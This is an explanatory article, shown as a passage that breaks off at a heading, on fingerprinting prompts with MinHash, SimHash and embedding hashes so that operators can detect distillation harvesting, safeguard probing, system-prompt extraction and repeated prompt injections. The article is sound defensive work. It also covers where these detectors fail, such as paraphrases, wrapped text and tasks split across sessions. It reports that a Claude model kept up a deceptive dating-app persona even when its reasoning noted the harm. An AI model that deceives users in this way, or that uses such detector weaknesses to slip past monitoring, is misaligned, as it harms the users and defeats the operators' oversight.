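# Detecting near-duplicate and systematically varied prompts with locality-sensitive hashes

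## Why an operator compares prompts with one another

Prompt fingerprinting is a way for an operator (the company that runs an AI system) to monitor the prompts it receives. The operator computes a short code, or fingerprint, from each incoming prompt and compares it with a query log, the stored fingerprints of earlier prompts. The codes come from a locality-sensitive hash, a function that tends to give similar texts similar codes, so a close match indicates that somebody has sent this prompt, or one much like it, before. Researchers call the broader approach stateful detection because it involves comparing each query with earlier ones as well as examining its content. Stateful detection was first used to protect image classifiers.

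### What a filter misses when it reads one prompt at a time

A typical safety filter scores one prompt or one conversation for signs of harm, then passes or blocks it. This gives it no evidence of harm that comes from the number of requests or from what somebody does with the answers. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio with more than 20 dating apps. Most of the profiles that users saw were personas played by Anthropic's Claude models. Over 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. The studio's standing instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception or the money-making. In a few sampled exchanges, the model's written reasoning mentioned the harm, but the reply stayed in persona.

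Users can also split a harmful project into innocent-looking subtasks and spread them over separate sessions, so that the goal doesn't appear in any one session, as *Magnet* (2026) describes. Fingerprints are better suited to repetitive activity and may not help much here, since the subtasks need not resemble each other.

In model extraction, someone queries a model many times and trains a copy on the answers. The queries often come from ordinary sources such as encyclopaedia text or medical questions. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested whether such queries are easier to detect as a group than one at a time. They built windows of 1,500 queries, some benign, some entirely from an attacker and some mixed, and compared each window as a whole with past benign traffic. This caught every all-attack window and flagged 0.3% of the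 benign ones. Two methods that score each query separately caught nearly all the all-attack windows, but they also flagged 14.2% and 12.5% of the benign ones. When attack queries made up only 5% of a window, the whole-window test caught 59.0% of such windows. One of the single-query methods caught 70.5%, but it had a much higher false-alarm rate.

The benign queries in that experiment came from a handful of public datasets, and live traffic is less orderly. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) ran the same kind of test on a log of real chats and falsely flagged 11.6% of the samples of weekly traffic, against a target of 1%. Prompts taken together do carry a signal that single prompts lack, but an operator looking for it cannot assume that benign traffic stays constant.

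### What operators look for

Comparing prompts can reveal repeated probing of a safeguard. Anthropic reports that an AI lab sent Claude over twelve thousand test requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would make the model reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the lab then built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 attempts still lets one through, but an operator who notices the series of attempts can act before the attacker works out which techniques succeeded.

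Probing is recognisable when the attempts refine one another. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract a system prompt, the instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's text. The detector links similar queries into groups and scores each group by its size and the strength of its links. Benign queries stay isolated or form small, loose groups, while step-by-step probing produces large, dense ones. Twelve thousand different techniques would be harder to detect with this method, because they may share a purpose but very little wording.

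Comparing prompts can also reveal bulk harvesting of answers for distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies do this legitimately with their own models, or with open models whose licences allow it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls distillation "adversarial" only when the student's developer collects the outputs covertly, often against the teacher's terms of use. The largest campaign that Anthropic has measured, which it attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, added one fixed prompt to every request so that Claude would write out its reasoning. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million a day, an average of fewer than 900 per account. A limit on each account's volume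 would have to be fairly tight to stop that, but a fixed prompt repeated millions of times is very easy to detect by fingerprinting.

The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on what they call industrial-scale distillation by China-based companies. According to CyberScoop, the agencies say these campaigns date back to 2024 and are the core of those companies' AI development strategy.

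Operators also want to recognise attack prompts they have already seen. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes this problem at Microsoft, where several AI services run behind separate privacy boundaries. When one service detects a prompt injection (text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions), privacy rules prevent it from sharing the prompt with the others, where the same attack may go unnoticed for months. Antivirus companies long ago began exchanging signatures of malicious files to deal with a similar problem. *BinaryShield* proposes an equivalent for prompts, in which the service that found the attack sends out a fingerprint and the others search their own logs for close matches. This purpose differs from detecting probing and harvesting because a single match with a known attack is already worth a look, while a harvesting prompt means little until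 the operator has counted how often it comes.

### Five example prompts

Five short prompts show what "similar" can mean.

- **A:** "You are an expert analyst. Explain step by step how to test whether price changes caused the fall in sales."
- **B:** "You are an expert analyst. Explain step by step how to test whether price changes caused the drop in sales."
- **C:** "Acting as a specialist in data, set out each stage of checking if sales fell because prices moved."
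- **D:** "You are an expert analyst. Explain step by step how to test whether rainfall caused the rise in crop yields."
- **E:** "You are an expert analyst. Explain step by step how to test whether the fall in sales caused price changes."

Prompt A is harmless. It resembles a real "expert data analyst" prompt that, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), was recognizable as part of a distillation attack only when tens of thousands of variations arrived.

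B differs from A in one word out of twenty, which makes it a near-duplicate. C is a paraphrase, with the same meaning as A but only the words "in" and "sales" in common. D keeps A's first thirteen words but changes the subject. The fixed wording is a template, and the places where the content changes are slots. A script can produce thousands of such prompts by filling the slots from a list, which is called systematic variation.

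E contains exactly the same twenty words as A but asks the reverse question, so whether the two should match depends on the operator's purpose. They should match if the operator is counting the output of a harvesting script, since the same script produced both, but the match is false if the operator wants to know whether two users asked the same thing.

### Ordinary hashes and locality-sensitive hashes

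A hash function turns an input of any length into a code of fixed length. Engineers commonly use cryptographic hashes such as SHA-256 to find exact copies of a file, because the same input always gives the same code. These hashes are also designed so that a small change to the input, such as changing one letter of prompt A, produces a code that looks unrelated to the original. An operator who stores only these codes can therefore count exact repeats of A but can't use them to link A with B.

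A locality-sensitive hash has the opposite aim. Nilsimsa, an algorithm designed to catch near-duplicate spam, is a simple example. *Improving the Identification of Real-world Malware's DNS Covert Channels* (2025) explains that Nilsimsa slides a five-character window along the text, collects three-character sequences at each position, and assigns each sequence to one of 256 counters. The final 256-bit code records which counters are above average. A one-letter edit affects only the few windows that contain that letter, so most counters keep their values and most bits stay the same. The paper applied Nilsimsa to internet domain names, and names that differ by a single character get nearly identical codes, but this is evidence about short strings of characters and not yet about prompts.

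The formal definition, which *TENNOR* (2026) gives in its standard form, concerns a whole family of hash functions from which one draws a function *h* at random. Choose a distance *d* between inputs, a radius *r* and a factor *c* greater than 1. The family is (*r*, *cr*, *p*₁, *p*₂)-sensitive if two conditions hold for any inputs *x* and *y*:

- if *d*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *r*, then *h*(*x*) = *h*(*y*) with probability at least *p*₁;
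- if *d*(*x*, *y*) > *cr*, then *h*(*x*) = *h*(*y*) with probability at most *p*₂.

The family is useful when *p*₁ is larger than *p*₂. Suppose that each prompt has a 256-bit code, and let *h* read the bit at one randomly chosen position. Two codes that differ at 16 positions agree on that bit with probability 240/256, or about 94%, while two that differ at 128 positions agree with probability 50%. One bit separates these cases poorly, so practical schemes combine many draws of *h*. The guarantee is still only probabilistic, so some similar prompts will fail to collide and some dissimilar ones will collide.

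The choice of hash greatly affects how many real prompts an operator identifies as duplicates. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared exact matching with a locality-sensitive method on 13,197 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Exact matching identified 5.81% as duplicates, while the locality-sensitive method, which looked for prompts with nearly the same three-word sequences, identified 31.32%. These figures count matches in a general chat log, whether or not they involved misuse, and show that ordinary people's prompts often resemble one another.

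### Comparing meaning

A and C have almost no words in common, so a method that looks only at wording cannot be expected to connect them. For that an operator needs an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces from a text. Because of its training, the network gives texts with similar meanings embeddings that are close together, so the operator can compare two texts by measuring the distance between their embeddings. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings treated as vectors *u* and *v*, or *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖). It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

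Gill and colleagues rely on this property to find variants of an attack, since using synonyms or slightly rewording a sentence moves its embedding only a short distance. C is a complete rewrite of A, which is a harder test than a few synonyms. E may cause the opposite problem, because it shares A's topic and vocabulary, so its embedding could be close to A's even though the question is reversed. Embeddings also take up a lot of space, typically 32 bits per number, and a locality-sensitive hash can shorten them into compact codes, as it does text.

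### The steps of a monitoring system

The operator first prepares the prompt, for instance by tidying its formatting and replacing names or account numbers with placeholders. It then computes a fingerprint from the wording, the embedding, or both, and searches the query log for fingerprints close to it. Next it counts the matches and the accounts that sent them, measures how quickly the matches arrived, and compares these figures with what benign traffic normally produces. If the figures are unusual, or if the prompt matches a known attack, the operator responds. It might pass a short list of accounts to a human reviewer or ask a user to verify their identity. In a clear case, it might block the requests and ban the accounts.

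### Why a match does not settle intent

Prompt D could come from a harvesting script that works through a list of causes and effects to collect the model's reasoning. It could just as well come from a food retailer's reporting tool that sends the same question each week about a different product or supplier. The fingerprint would be the same in both cases because the text would be identical.

Benign users often send similar prompts too. Khilar gives the examples of hundreds of students working on the same problems before a homework deadline, and companies whose scripts send templated prompts from several accounts. When he simulated benign users running a public set of maths questions through a model from 3 or 10 accounts, his detector fired in 79–80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that every harvesting method it lists has benign uses.

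Khilar also gives an upper bound on how often any detector can catch a campaign. Suppose that a benign group whose queries follow the same statistical pattern as the campaign's appears in a fraction π of weeks, independently of the other traffic. A test that catches the campaign with probability β must also flag the benign group with probability β, so its false-alarm rate is at least πβ. If the operator tolerates a false-alarm rate of at most α, then β cannot exceed α/π. With a tolerance of 1% and a lookalike group in one week out of five, no test can catch the campaign more than 5% of the time, whatever fingerprint it uses.

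Evidence from outside the prompts, such as how an account pays and connects, can change it. Anthropic uses account metadata to look for networks of proxy services, which resell access to its models, and tries to trace them to a particular organisation. The retailer's account metadata should look quite different, even if every prompt its accounts send is a copy of D.

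## Fingerprinting the wording of a prompt

The two standard ways to fingerprint wording are MinHash and SimHash. Both come from web search, where companies had to find copies of the same page among billions. Both break a text into small pieces, hash the pieces and combine the results. They are still used for language models, and *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (Zhou, He et al., 2025) lists hash-based matching among the current methods for removing duplicates from training data. Their use on prompts is less familiar. A prompt is often much shorter than a web page, and it may arrive with thousands of words the user didn't write.

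### Preparing the text

A hash function gives unrelated codes for "Price" and "price", or for two copies of a sentence that differ only by an extra space. The operator therefore tidies the text first, typically by converting it to lower case, reducing each run of spaces to one and dropping punctuation. In *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages* (2006), Henzinger stripped out the HTML markup and treated every unbroken run of letters and digits as a word. In *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (2007), Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, who built a duplicate detector at Google, mention further options, such as dropping very common words and reducing "changes" and "changed" to a common stem.

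Look-alike characters need a separate step. The Cyrillic letter "е" looks the same as the Latin "e" but has a different character code, so "test" spelled with the Cyrillic letter is hashed as a different word. Unicode's compatibility normalisation merges some variants, such as full-width letters, but does not convert the Cyrillic letter to the Latin one. The operator needs a table of confusable characters for that, which the Unicode Consortium publishes. The table will garble Russian text, but this does little harm if the operator applies it to every prompt and uses the result only for comparison.

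The rule for splitting text into words can visibly affect which texts match. Henzinger split web addresses at slashes and dots, so pages that differed only in their address usually differed by two to four words. Many of these pairs fell just within her threshold for a SimHash match, and pairs that differed only in their address made up 72% of the correct matches SimHash found. A different splitting rule could have changed her results considerably.

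The operator also has to decide which text to fingerprint. A request to a chat model usually contains more than the user's latest message. The application may put a system prompt before it, the user may attach documents, and the software normally resends the earlier turns of the conversation. If the operator fingerprints the whole request, the fifth request in a long conversation will match the fourth, because it repeats nearly all of the same text. Two employees' requests will also match if they ask unrelated questions about the same 40-page contract.

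Discarding everything except the user's latest message can remove evidence. In the largest harvesting campaign that Anthropic has measured, the repeated part was a fixed prompt added to every request, which an operator might have discarded with the surrounding text. It is probably safest to compute separate fingerprints for the system prompt, each attachment and the latest message. This takes more storage, but it lets the operator distinguish one application that receives many different questions from one question that arrives through many applications. Replacing names and account numbers with placeholders is also part of preparing the text for fingerprinting, though operators do it mainly for privacy.

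### Shingles

A shingle is a short sequence of consecutive words or characters. Prompt A begins "You are an expert analyst", so its first three-word shingles are "you are an", "are an expert" and "an expert analyst". A text of *n* words has *n* − 2 three-word shingles, so A, which has 20 words, has 18. The operator can then compare two prompts by comparing their sets of shingles, as described in the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items*.

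The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of shingles that two sets share divided by the number in their union. A and B differ only in one word, which is "fall" in A and "drop" in B. Three of A's 18 shingles contain "fall", so the two prompts share the other 15. Their union has 18 + 18 − 15 = 21 shingles, so changing one word in twenty lowers the similarity from 1 to 15/21, or about 0.71.

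Manku and colleagues point out that short shingles make different documents look alike, while long ones make similar documents look different. Single-word shingles don't capture word order, so A and E, the reversed question, would have identical sets. Henzinger used eight-word shingles for web pages. At that length, A would have only 13 shingles, and the one-word change in B would alter three of them.

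### MinHash

Comparing full sets of shingles is slow and takes a lot of storage. MinHash avoids both problems by keeping a small random sample of each set. It is a locality-sensitive hash family, a kind of family that *Approximate Nearest Neighbors* (Indyk and Motwani, 1998) introduced to find the stored point nearest to a query without comparing the query with every point. *In Defense of MinHash Over SimHash* (Shrivastava and Li, 2014) defines these families in terms of similarity instead of distance: inputs with a similarity of at least *S*₀ collide with probability at least *p*₁, and inputs with a similarity of at most *cS*₀, where *c* is smaller than 1, collide with probability at most *p*₂.

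To choose a MinHash function, the operator puts all possible shingles in a random order. In practice, an ordinary hash function produces this order by assigning each shingle an effectively random number. The MinHash of a prompt is the smallest number assigned to any of its shingles.

The probability that two prompts have the same MinHash is exactly their Jaccard similarity *s*. Because the order is random, each distinct shingle in the two prompts is equally likely to have the smallest number. The MinHashes agree if both prompts contain the shingle with the smallest number, and differ if only one does, because the other prompt's minimum is then larger. The probability of agreement is therefore the number of shared shingles divided by the total number of distinct shingles, which is the definition of *s*. For A and B it is 15/21. MinHash thus satisfies the formal definition with *p*₁ equal to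 the upper similarity level and *p*₂ equal to the lower one.

Comparing one MinHash from each prompt shows only whether the two match, so the operator computes many, each with a different random order. The share that match estimates *s*. With 100 MinHashes per prompt, the standard error for A and B is the square root of 0.71 × 0.29 / 100, or about 0.045.

A fingerprint of a hundred 64-bit numbers takes 800 bytes, which may be more than the prompt itself. In their analysis, Shrivastava and Li found that keeping only the last 8 bits of each number, or even 4, made little difference to search efficiency. With 8 bits, the fingerprint shrinks to 100 bytes.

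### Banding

An operator with a billion logged prompts can't compare each new one with all of them, even by fingerprint. Banding narrows the search by dividing each prompt's MinHashes into *b* bands of *r* rows each and treating two prompts as a candidate pair only if they agree on every row of at least one band. In practice, each band has its own lookup table. The operator looks up the new prompt's bands and compares it only with earlier prompts that share at least one of them.

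The probability of becoming a candidate follows in three steps. Two prompts agree on one row with probability *s*, and on all *r* rows of a band with probability *s*^*r*. They fail to agree fully on that band with probability 1 − *s*^*r*, and on every one of the *b* bands with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. So they become a candidate pair with probability

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

This probability follows an S-shaped curve as *s* increases, rising most steeply near (1/*b*)^(1/*r*), which is about 0.55 for 20 bands of 5 rows. A single MinHash agrees 70% of the time for prompts with similarity 0.7 and 40% of the time for prompts with similarity 0.4. With banding, these prompts match in at least one band 97.5% and 18.6% of the time, respectively.

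The example prompts give the following results with three-word shingles and the same 20 bands of 5 rows.

| Pair | Shared shingles | Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (one word changed) | 15 of 21 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| A and E (question reversed) | 13 of 23 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| A and D (same template, new content) | 11 of 25 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| A and C (paraphrase) | 0 of 34 | 0 | 0 |

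E, the reversed question, is much more likely than D, the same template with new content, to match A. E reorders A's phrases but keeps most of them whole, so it loses only the shingles at the joins, whereas D replaces most of the words after "whether". This is a problem when counting a harvesting script's output, because D matters as much as E, and when finding users who asked the same question, because E is a false match.

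The figure for D is less discouraging when the script sends many prompts. If every prompt from the template has the same 11 fixed shingles and 7 new ones, the chance that all five minimum hashes in a given band come from the fixed shingles is (11/18)^5, or about 8.5%. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 20 bands is about 83%. Once the log holds many of these prompts, a new one has roughly an 83% chance of sharing a table entry with an earlier one, compared with 28% for any particular pair.

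Changing the number and size of the bands moves the curve. With 25 bands of 4 rows, the same 100 hashes make D a candidate 62% of the time, but they also make E one 93% of the time, and the operator has many more false candidates to check. With 10 bands of 10 rows, E and D become candidates only 3% and 0.3% of the time, but the search also misses most near-duplicates, since B matches A only 30% of the time.

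Settings that suit documents may therefore be wrong for prompts. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) searched training text using sequences of five words or word pieces and 9,000 minimum hashes, arranged in 450 bands of 20 rows. With five-word sequences, A and B share 13 of 19, a similarity of 0.68, and this arrangement would make them a candidate pair only about 20% of the time. A one-word edit to a long document lowers similarity much less, so the same settings would rarely miss the edited copy.

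Lee and colleagues then compared the candidates more carefully. They counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1. They kept pairs that scored above 0.8. If we count in words, B scores 0.95 against A, D scores 0.75 and E scores 0.70, so this kind of check would keep B, the near-duplicate, and reject D and E. It also ranks D above E, while shingles rank E above D, so an operator could use loose banding and leave the final decision to this check.

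Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this approach works well on templated text. In C4, a large collection of web pages, they found 280 groups of near-duplicates with over 5,000 members each, including one with 250,933. Much of the duplicated text was computer-generated and identical except for names of places, businesses, products and dates, such as an airline advertisement with different cities filled in. A harvesting script with a few short slots would produce similar text, although they did not test prompts.

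### SimHash

SimHash produces a single short code, usually of 64 bits, in which similar texts differ at only a few positions. The number of differing positions is the Hamming distance. Manku and colleagues compute the code as follows:

1. Split the text into features, such as words, and give each a weight.
2. Hash each feature to 64 bits with an ordinary hash function.
3. Start 64 counters at zero. For each feature, add its weight to the counters where its hash has a 1, and subtract it where the hash has a 0.
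4. Write a 1 for each counter that ends above zero and a 0 for the rest.

A four-bit example shows why a small edit usually has a small effect. Suppose the words "price", "caused" and "sales" each have weight 1 and hash to 1010, 1100 and 1001. The counters end at 3, −1, −1 and −1, so the code is 1000. If somebody replaces "sales" with a word that hashes to 0101, the counters become 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the code is 1100. The new word's hash differs from the old one in the first two bits, but only the second bit of the code changes, because the other two words both have a 1 in the first position and keep that counter positive. In a longer text, each word has even less influence.

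If each text is represented as a vector with one coordinate per feature, any two texts are separated by an angle θ. In the textbook form of SimHash, each bit records which side of a random plane through the origin the vector falls on. In the two-dimensional slice that contains both vectors, this plane appears as a line at a random angle, and it separates them only if it falls within θ. That happens with probability θ/π, so the bits agree with probability 1 − θ/π. SimHash therefore measures cosine similarity, whereas MinHash measures Jaccard similarity. The counters above add or subtract each feature's weight instead of using a truly random plane, but they behave in roughly the same way.

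This gives the approximate number of bits, out of 64, in which each example should differ from A.

| Compared with A | Features are single words | Features are three-word shingles |
|---|---|---|
| B (one word changed) | 6 | 12 |
| E (question reversed) | 0 | 16 |
| D (same template, new content) | 12 | 19 |
| C (paraphrase) | 30 | 32 |

Two unrelated texts differ in 32 bits on average, so C looks almost or entirely unrelated to A. When the code is computed from single words, word order doesn't affect it, so E gets the same code as A.

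Weights can reduce the influence of common words. The usual choice is inverse document frequency, which gives a word less weight the more documents contain it. Manku and colleagues note that this frequency changes as the collection grows. In a query log, codes from March and June would therefore use different weights and be harder to compare. The changing weights could also hide a campaign, since a template that arrives a million times makes its own words common and lowers their weight. An operator could avoid both problems by taking the weights from a fixed sample of earlier traffic and recalculating the stored codes whenever the sample changes.

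### Searching for codes a few bits apart

A 64-bit SimHash code takes up just 8 bytes, but an ordinary index finds only exact matches. The operator could find every code that differs from a new one in exactly three bits by looking up each possibility separately, but that would take 41,664 lookups.

Manku and colleagues found a quicker method, which splits each 64-bit code into four 16-bit blocks. If two codes differ in at most three bits, the differences fall in at most three blocks, so at least one block must be identical. The operator keeps four sorted copies of the log, each with a different block moved to the front. For a new code, the operator searches each copy for entries with the same first block, then counts the differing bits in the remaining blocks.

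With billions of codes, matching on 16 bits still returns a lot of entries, about 256,000 per lookup by the paper's calculation. More copies make each lookup more selective. If the operator cuts the code into six blocks, at least three must be identical, and there are 20 ways to choose three blocks out of six. Twenty sorted copies therefore guarantee a match on 31 to 33 bits, and each lookup returns about eight entries at most. Ten copies, from five blocks, return about 512. (The paper takes its log to hold 2³⁴ codes, which it calls 8 billion, although the true figure is about 17 billion.)

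For large batches, Manku and colleagues reverse the arrangement by building the sorted copies from the new codes, which fit in memory, and scanning the old codes against them. They estimate that 200 parallel processes can check a million new codes against 8 billion stored ones in less than 100 seconds. An operator that needs only a daily report on harvesting could probably run such a batch overnight, but stopping probing as it happens requires the faster lookups.

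To choose the threshold, they sampled pairs of web pages at each distance from 1 to 10 bits and labelled them by hand. At a threshold of three bits, precision (the share of reported pairs that are near-duplicates) and recall (the share of near-duplicates that the method reports) were both near 0.75. The sample stopped at 10 bits, so the recall figure leaves out any near-duplicates that are further apart.

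That omission could be serious for short prompts. If the 64 bits behave independently, A and B would fall within three bits of each other about 12% of the time with single words as features, and about 0.1% with three-word shingles. Changing one word in a page of a thousand different words would alter about one bit on average. The three-bit threshold is therefore sensible for web pages, but it would miss most one-word edits to a prompt as short as A. A looser threshold would help, but it would require more sorted copies or longer lists to check.

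### How the two compare on documents

Henzinger ran both methods on 1.6 billion distinct web pages and gave each 48 bytes of storage per page. Her version of MinHash combined 84 minimum hashes into six groups of 14 and reported a pair if at least two groups agreed. Her SimHash used 384 bits and required 372 to agree. She chose that threshold so that both methods found similar numbers of correct pairs. A human evaluator checked nearly 2,000 pairs from each method. The precision was 0.38 for MinHash and 0.50 for SimHash.

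Both methods did well on pairs from different sites (precision of 0.86 and 0.90) and badly on pairs from the same site (0.34 and 0.36). Pages on one site often share a lot of standard text and differ only in the main item, such as the product for sale. SimHash did better overall mainly because a smaller share of its pairs came from the same site, 74% against 92%.

Henzinger counted a match between two shopping pages as an error if they had the same surrounding text but different products, because a search engine should keep both. An operator looking for harvesting scripts wants to find prompts with the same template and different content, so that operator would find many of these matches useful. Her precision figures are therefore a poor measure of how well either method finds templates. They are more relevant to an operator who wants to know whether two users asked for the same thing.

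Her two largest sources of error also show which templates suit which method. Pages from a database of DNA sequences had 200 to 400 words and differed in one continuous stretch of 10 to 30 words. MinHash often reported these as duplicates, since a single long change leaves the shingles elsewhere intact, but SimHash rarely did. Pages from a British business directory had about 1,000 words and differed in one to five words, not necessarily adjacent. SimHash reported many of these pairs as duplicates, while MinHash reported none in the sample, because each scattered change alters several shingles. By analogy, MinHash should be better at linking prompts with one long slot, and SimHash at linking long prompts with several short ones.

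Only about 4% of the pairs that each method reported also met the other's threshold. Henzinger therefore ran MinHash first and kept only the pairs that agreed on at least 355 of the 384 SimHash bits. On pairs that she had not used to choose this threshold, precision rose to 0.79, and the combination kept 79% of the correct pairs that MinHash had found. An operator who wants to miss as few pairs as possible could instead accept a match from either method.

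Shrivastava and Li reach a different verdict, that MinHash is almost always better when a text's features are simply present or absent, as with a set of shingles. They first show that the two similarity measures are closely linked. If two sets have cosine similarity *S* and Jaccard similarity *R*, then

*S*² ≤ *R* ≤ *S*/(2 − *S*).

A search that is good at finding high Jaccard similarity must therefore also be good at finding high cosine similarity, so MinHash and SimHash can be used for the same task. In the standard theory, the time needed to search *n* items grows roughly as *n*^ρ, where ρ = log *p*₁ / log *p*₂, so a smaller ρ means a faster search. Suppose the operator wants items with cosine similarity of at least 0.9 and can ignore those below 0.45. Then ρ is about 0.36 for SimHash and, in the worst case, 0.17 for MinHash. For a billion items, *n*^ρ is about 1,700 for SimHash and 34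 for MinHash, ignoring constant factors.

Their experiments on six datasets agree with this. Most of the datasets were text or web data, but the result they highlight comes from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. To find the nearest neighbour 90% of the time, MinHash had to examine 0.6% of the images and SimHash 5%. MinHash did better even though the experiments defined nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, which SimHash measures directly.

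The two papers contradict each other less than it seems, because they measured different things. Shrivastava and Li measured how much of a collection a search must examine to find the mathematically closest items, while Henzinger measured whether a person would call the reported pairs duplicates. Henzinger's MinHash also had to fit into 48 bytes, so it required 14 hashes to agree at once. For an operator with a very large log, Shrivastava and Li's result is a good reason to prefer MinHash for the search itself. It doesn't guarantee that the prompts found will be the ones the operator cares about, and neither paper tested prompts.

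### Very short prompts

Changing one word in the middle of a prompt of *n* words, all different, changes three shingles, so the Jaccard similarity with the original is (*n* − 5)/(*n* + 1). At 50 words the similarity is 0.88, and the 20 bands of 5 rows almost never miss the pair. At 10 words it is 0.45, and the bands find the pair only 32% of the time. At five words it is zero, because the middle word belongs to every shingle. A prompt of one or two words has no three-word shingles.

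Changing a word lowers the similarity less with character shingles than with word shingles. "Translate this text into French" and "Translate this passage into French" have no three-word shingle in common, but they share 19 of their 38 distinct five-character shingles, a similarity of 0.5. For A and B, switching to character shingles raises the similarity from 0.71 to 0.85. Unrelated prompts also share some character shingles because they have word endings and common words in common, so the operator would need a higher similarity threshold.

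One of the datasets that Lee and colleagues studied contains texts of about this length, single sentences from news commentary with an average of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their MinHash search marked 4.86% of the training sentences as near-duplicates, including a pair that differed by a comma. Their search for exact repeats of at least 50 tokens found far less, because 90% of the sentences were shorter than that. An operator that borrows a minimum length from work on documents could exclude much of its traffic in the same way.

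Unedited short texts also match too easily. Manku and colleagues found unexpected concentrations of identical or similar codes from empty pages, "File not Found" messages and the login pages of popular bulletin-board software. The equivalent in a chat log would be "continue", "thanks" or "summarise this". Thousands of people send these every day, so the operator learns almost nothing from a match between two of them. It is probably best to count such prompts by exact match after tidying and leave them out of the similarity search.

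### Long shared prefixes

A shared prefix makes unrelated prompts look alike. A and C have no three-word shingles in common, but if an application puts the same 100-word system prompt in front of both, they share 98 shingles out of 136. Their similarity is then 0.72, slightly higher than the similarity between A and B without the system prompt. With a 1,000-word system prompt, the similarity between A and C rises to 0.96, and every request to the application becomes a candidate match for every other.

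SimHash has the same weakness, as the British business directory showed. Henzinger suggested detecting and removing the standard text, or using a slower, more careful method for pairs from the same site. An operator has an easier task than a search engine because it often knows where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. This doesn't help when the user pastes a long standard introduction into the message. The operator can then ignore shingles that are very common across the log, although this risks discarding the fixed part of a harvesting template along with harmless standard text.

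Wrapping text lowers the similarity when only one of the prompts has it. If somebody places A, unchanged, inside 500 words of other material, all 18 of A's shingles remain, but the union now has 518. The similarity falls to 0.03, and the chance of a candidate match with the bare prompt is about one in a million. Jaccard similarity compares whole texts, so it is a poor guide to whether one contains the other.

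Lee and colleagues found repeated passages inside otherwise different documents by using a suffix array, which lists every position in the combined text in the alphabetical order of what follows it. Repeated passages end up next to each other in the list. Their minimum match length of 50 tokens would exclude a prompt as short as A, while a lower minimum would catch A along with many ordinary phrases. The operator could also fingerprint long messages in overlapping sections of, say, 20 or 30 words, so that one section might contain most of A and little else.

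## Fingerprinting the meaning of a prompt

MinHash and SimHash can't link prompt A with its paraphrase C, because the two have no three-word phrase in common. An embedding model can, if it places them close together. Embeddings often have 768 numbers. Storing one at 32 bits per number takes 3,072 bytes, and comparing two by cosine similarity takes at least 768 multiplications. Keeping only one bit per number gives a 96-byte fingerprint, and a processor can count the bits that differ between two fingerprints with a few dozen simple instructions.

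### Random hyperplanes

The textbook form of SimHash, which uses random planes, works on embeddings as well as on words. It comes from *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* (Charikar, 2002). Charikar looked for hash functions whose collision probability equals the similarity of the inputs, and defined the similarity of two vectors as 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between them.

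To compute one bit, the operator draws a vector *r* at random, with every direction equally likely, and takes its dot product with the embedding *u*. The bit is 1 if *r*·*u* is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The points at right angles to *r* form a hyperplane, a flat surface through the origin that cuts the space in two, and the bit records which side *u* is on.

As before, two vectors *u* and *v* get different bits with probability θ/π. The full proof takes four steps:

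1. Together, *u* and *v* span a two-dimensional plane. Only the part of *r* that lies in this plane affects the two dot products, because the rest of *r* is at right angles to both vectors.
2. Since *r* favours no direction, its part in the plane is equally likely to point anywhere around the circle.
3. The product *r*·*u* is positive when *r* points within 90° of *u*, which is half the circle. The half-circle for *v* is the same one turned through θ, so the two disagree on two arcs of angle θ each.
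4. These arcs make up 2θ out of 2π, or θ/π of the circle.

*Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) states that the family is (θ, (1+ε)θ, 1−θ/π, 1−(1+ε)θ/π)-sensitive for angular distance, in the terms used earlier for hash families.

The operator draws 768 such vectors once and uses the same ones for every prompt. If the draws are independent, the Hamming distance between two fingerprints has a mean of 768 × θ/π. *Large-Scale Distributed Learning via Private On-Device Locality-Sensitive Hashing* (2023) gives the variance of the share of bits that differ, which implies a variance of 768 × (θ/π)(1 − θ/π) for the Hamming distance. A cosine of 0.9 means an angle of 0.451 radians, so each bit differs with probability 0.144. The expected distance is 110 bits, with a standard deviation of about 10.

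| Cosine similarity | Angle | Chance that a bit differs | Expected distance (of 768) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 0.144 | 110 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 45.6° | 0.253 | 194 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 72.5° | 0.403 | 310 | 14 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.5 | 384 | 14 |

A cut-off of 200 bits is more than eight standard deviations from both the 0.9 row and the 0.3 row, so the randomness of the hash would almost never cause one to be mistaken for the other. Most mistakes will come from the embedding.

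Producing 768 bits from 768 numbers takes about 590,000 multiplications, far fewer than running the embedding network. *Generic LSH Families for the Angular Distance Based on Johnson-Lindenstrauss Projections* (2017) notes that random vectors containing only +1 and −1 are enough, so additions and subtractions can replace the multiplications. *COD3S* (2020) applied the hashing method to sentence embeddings to help a text generator produce sentences with different meanings.

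### Taking the sign of each coordinate

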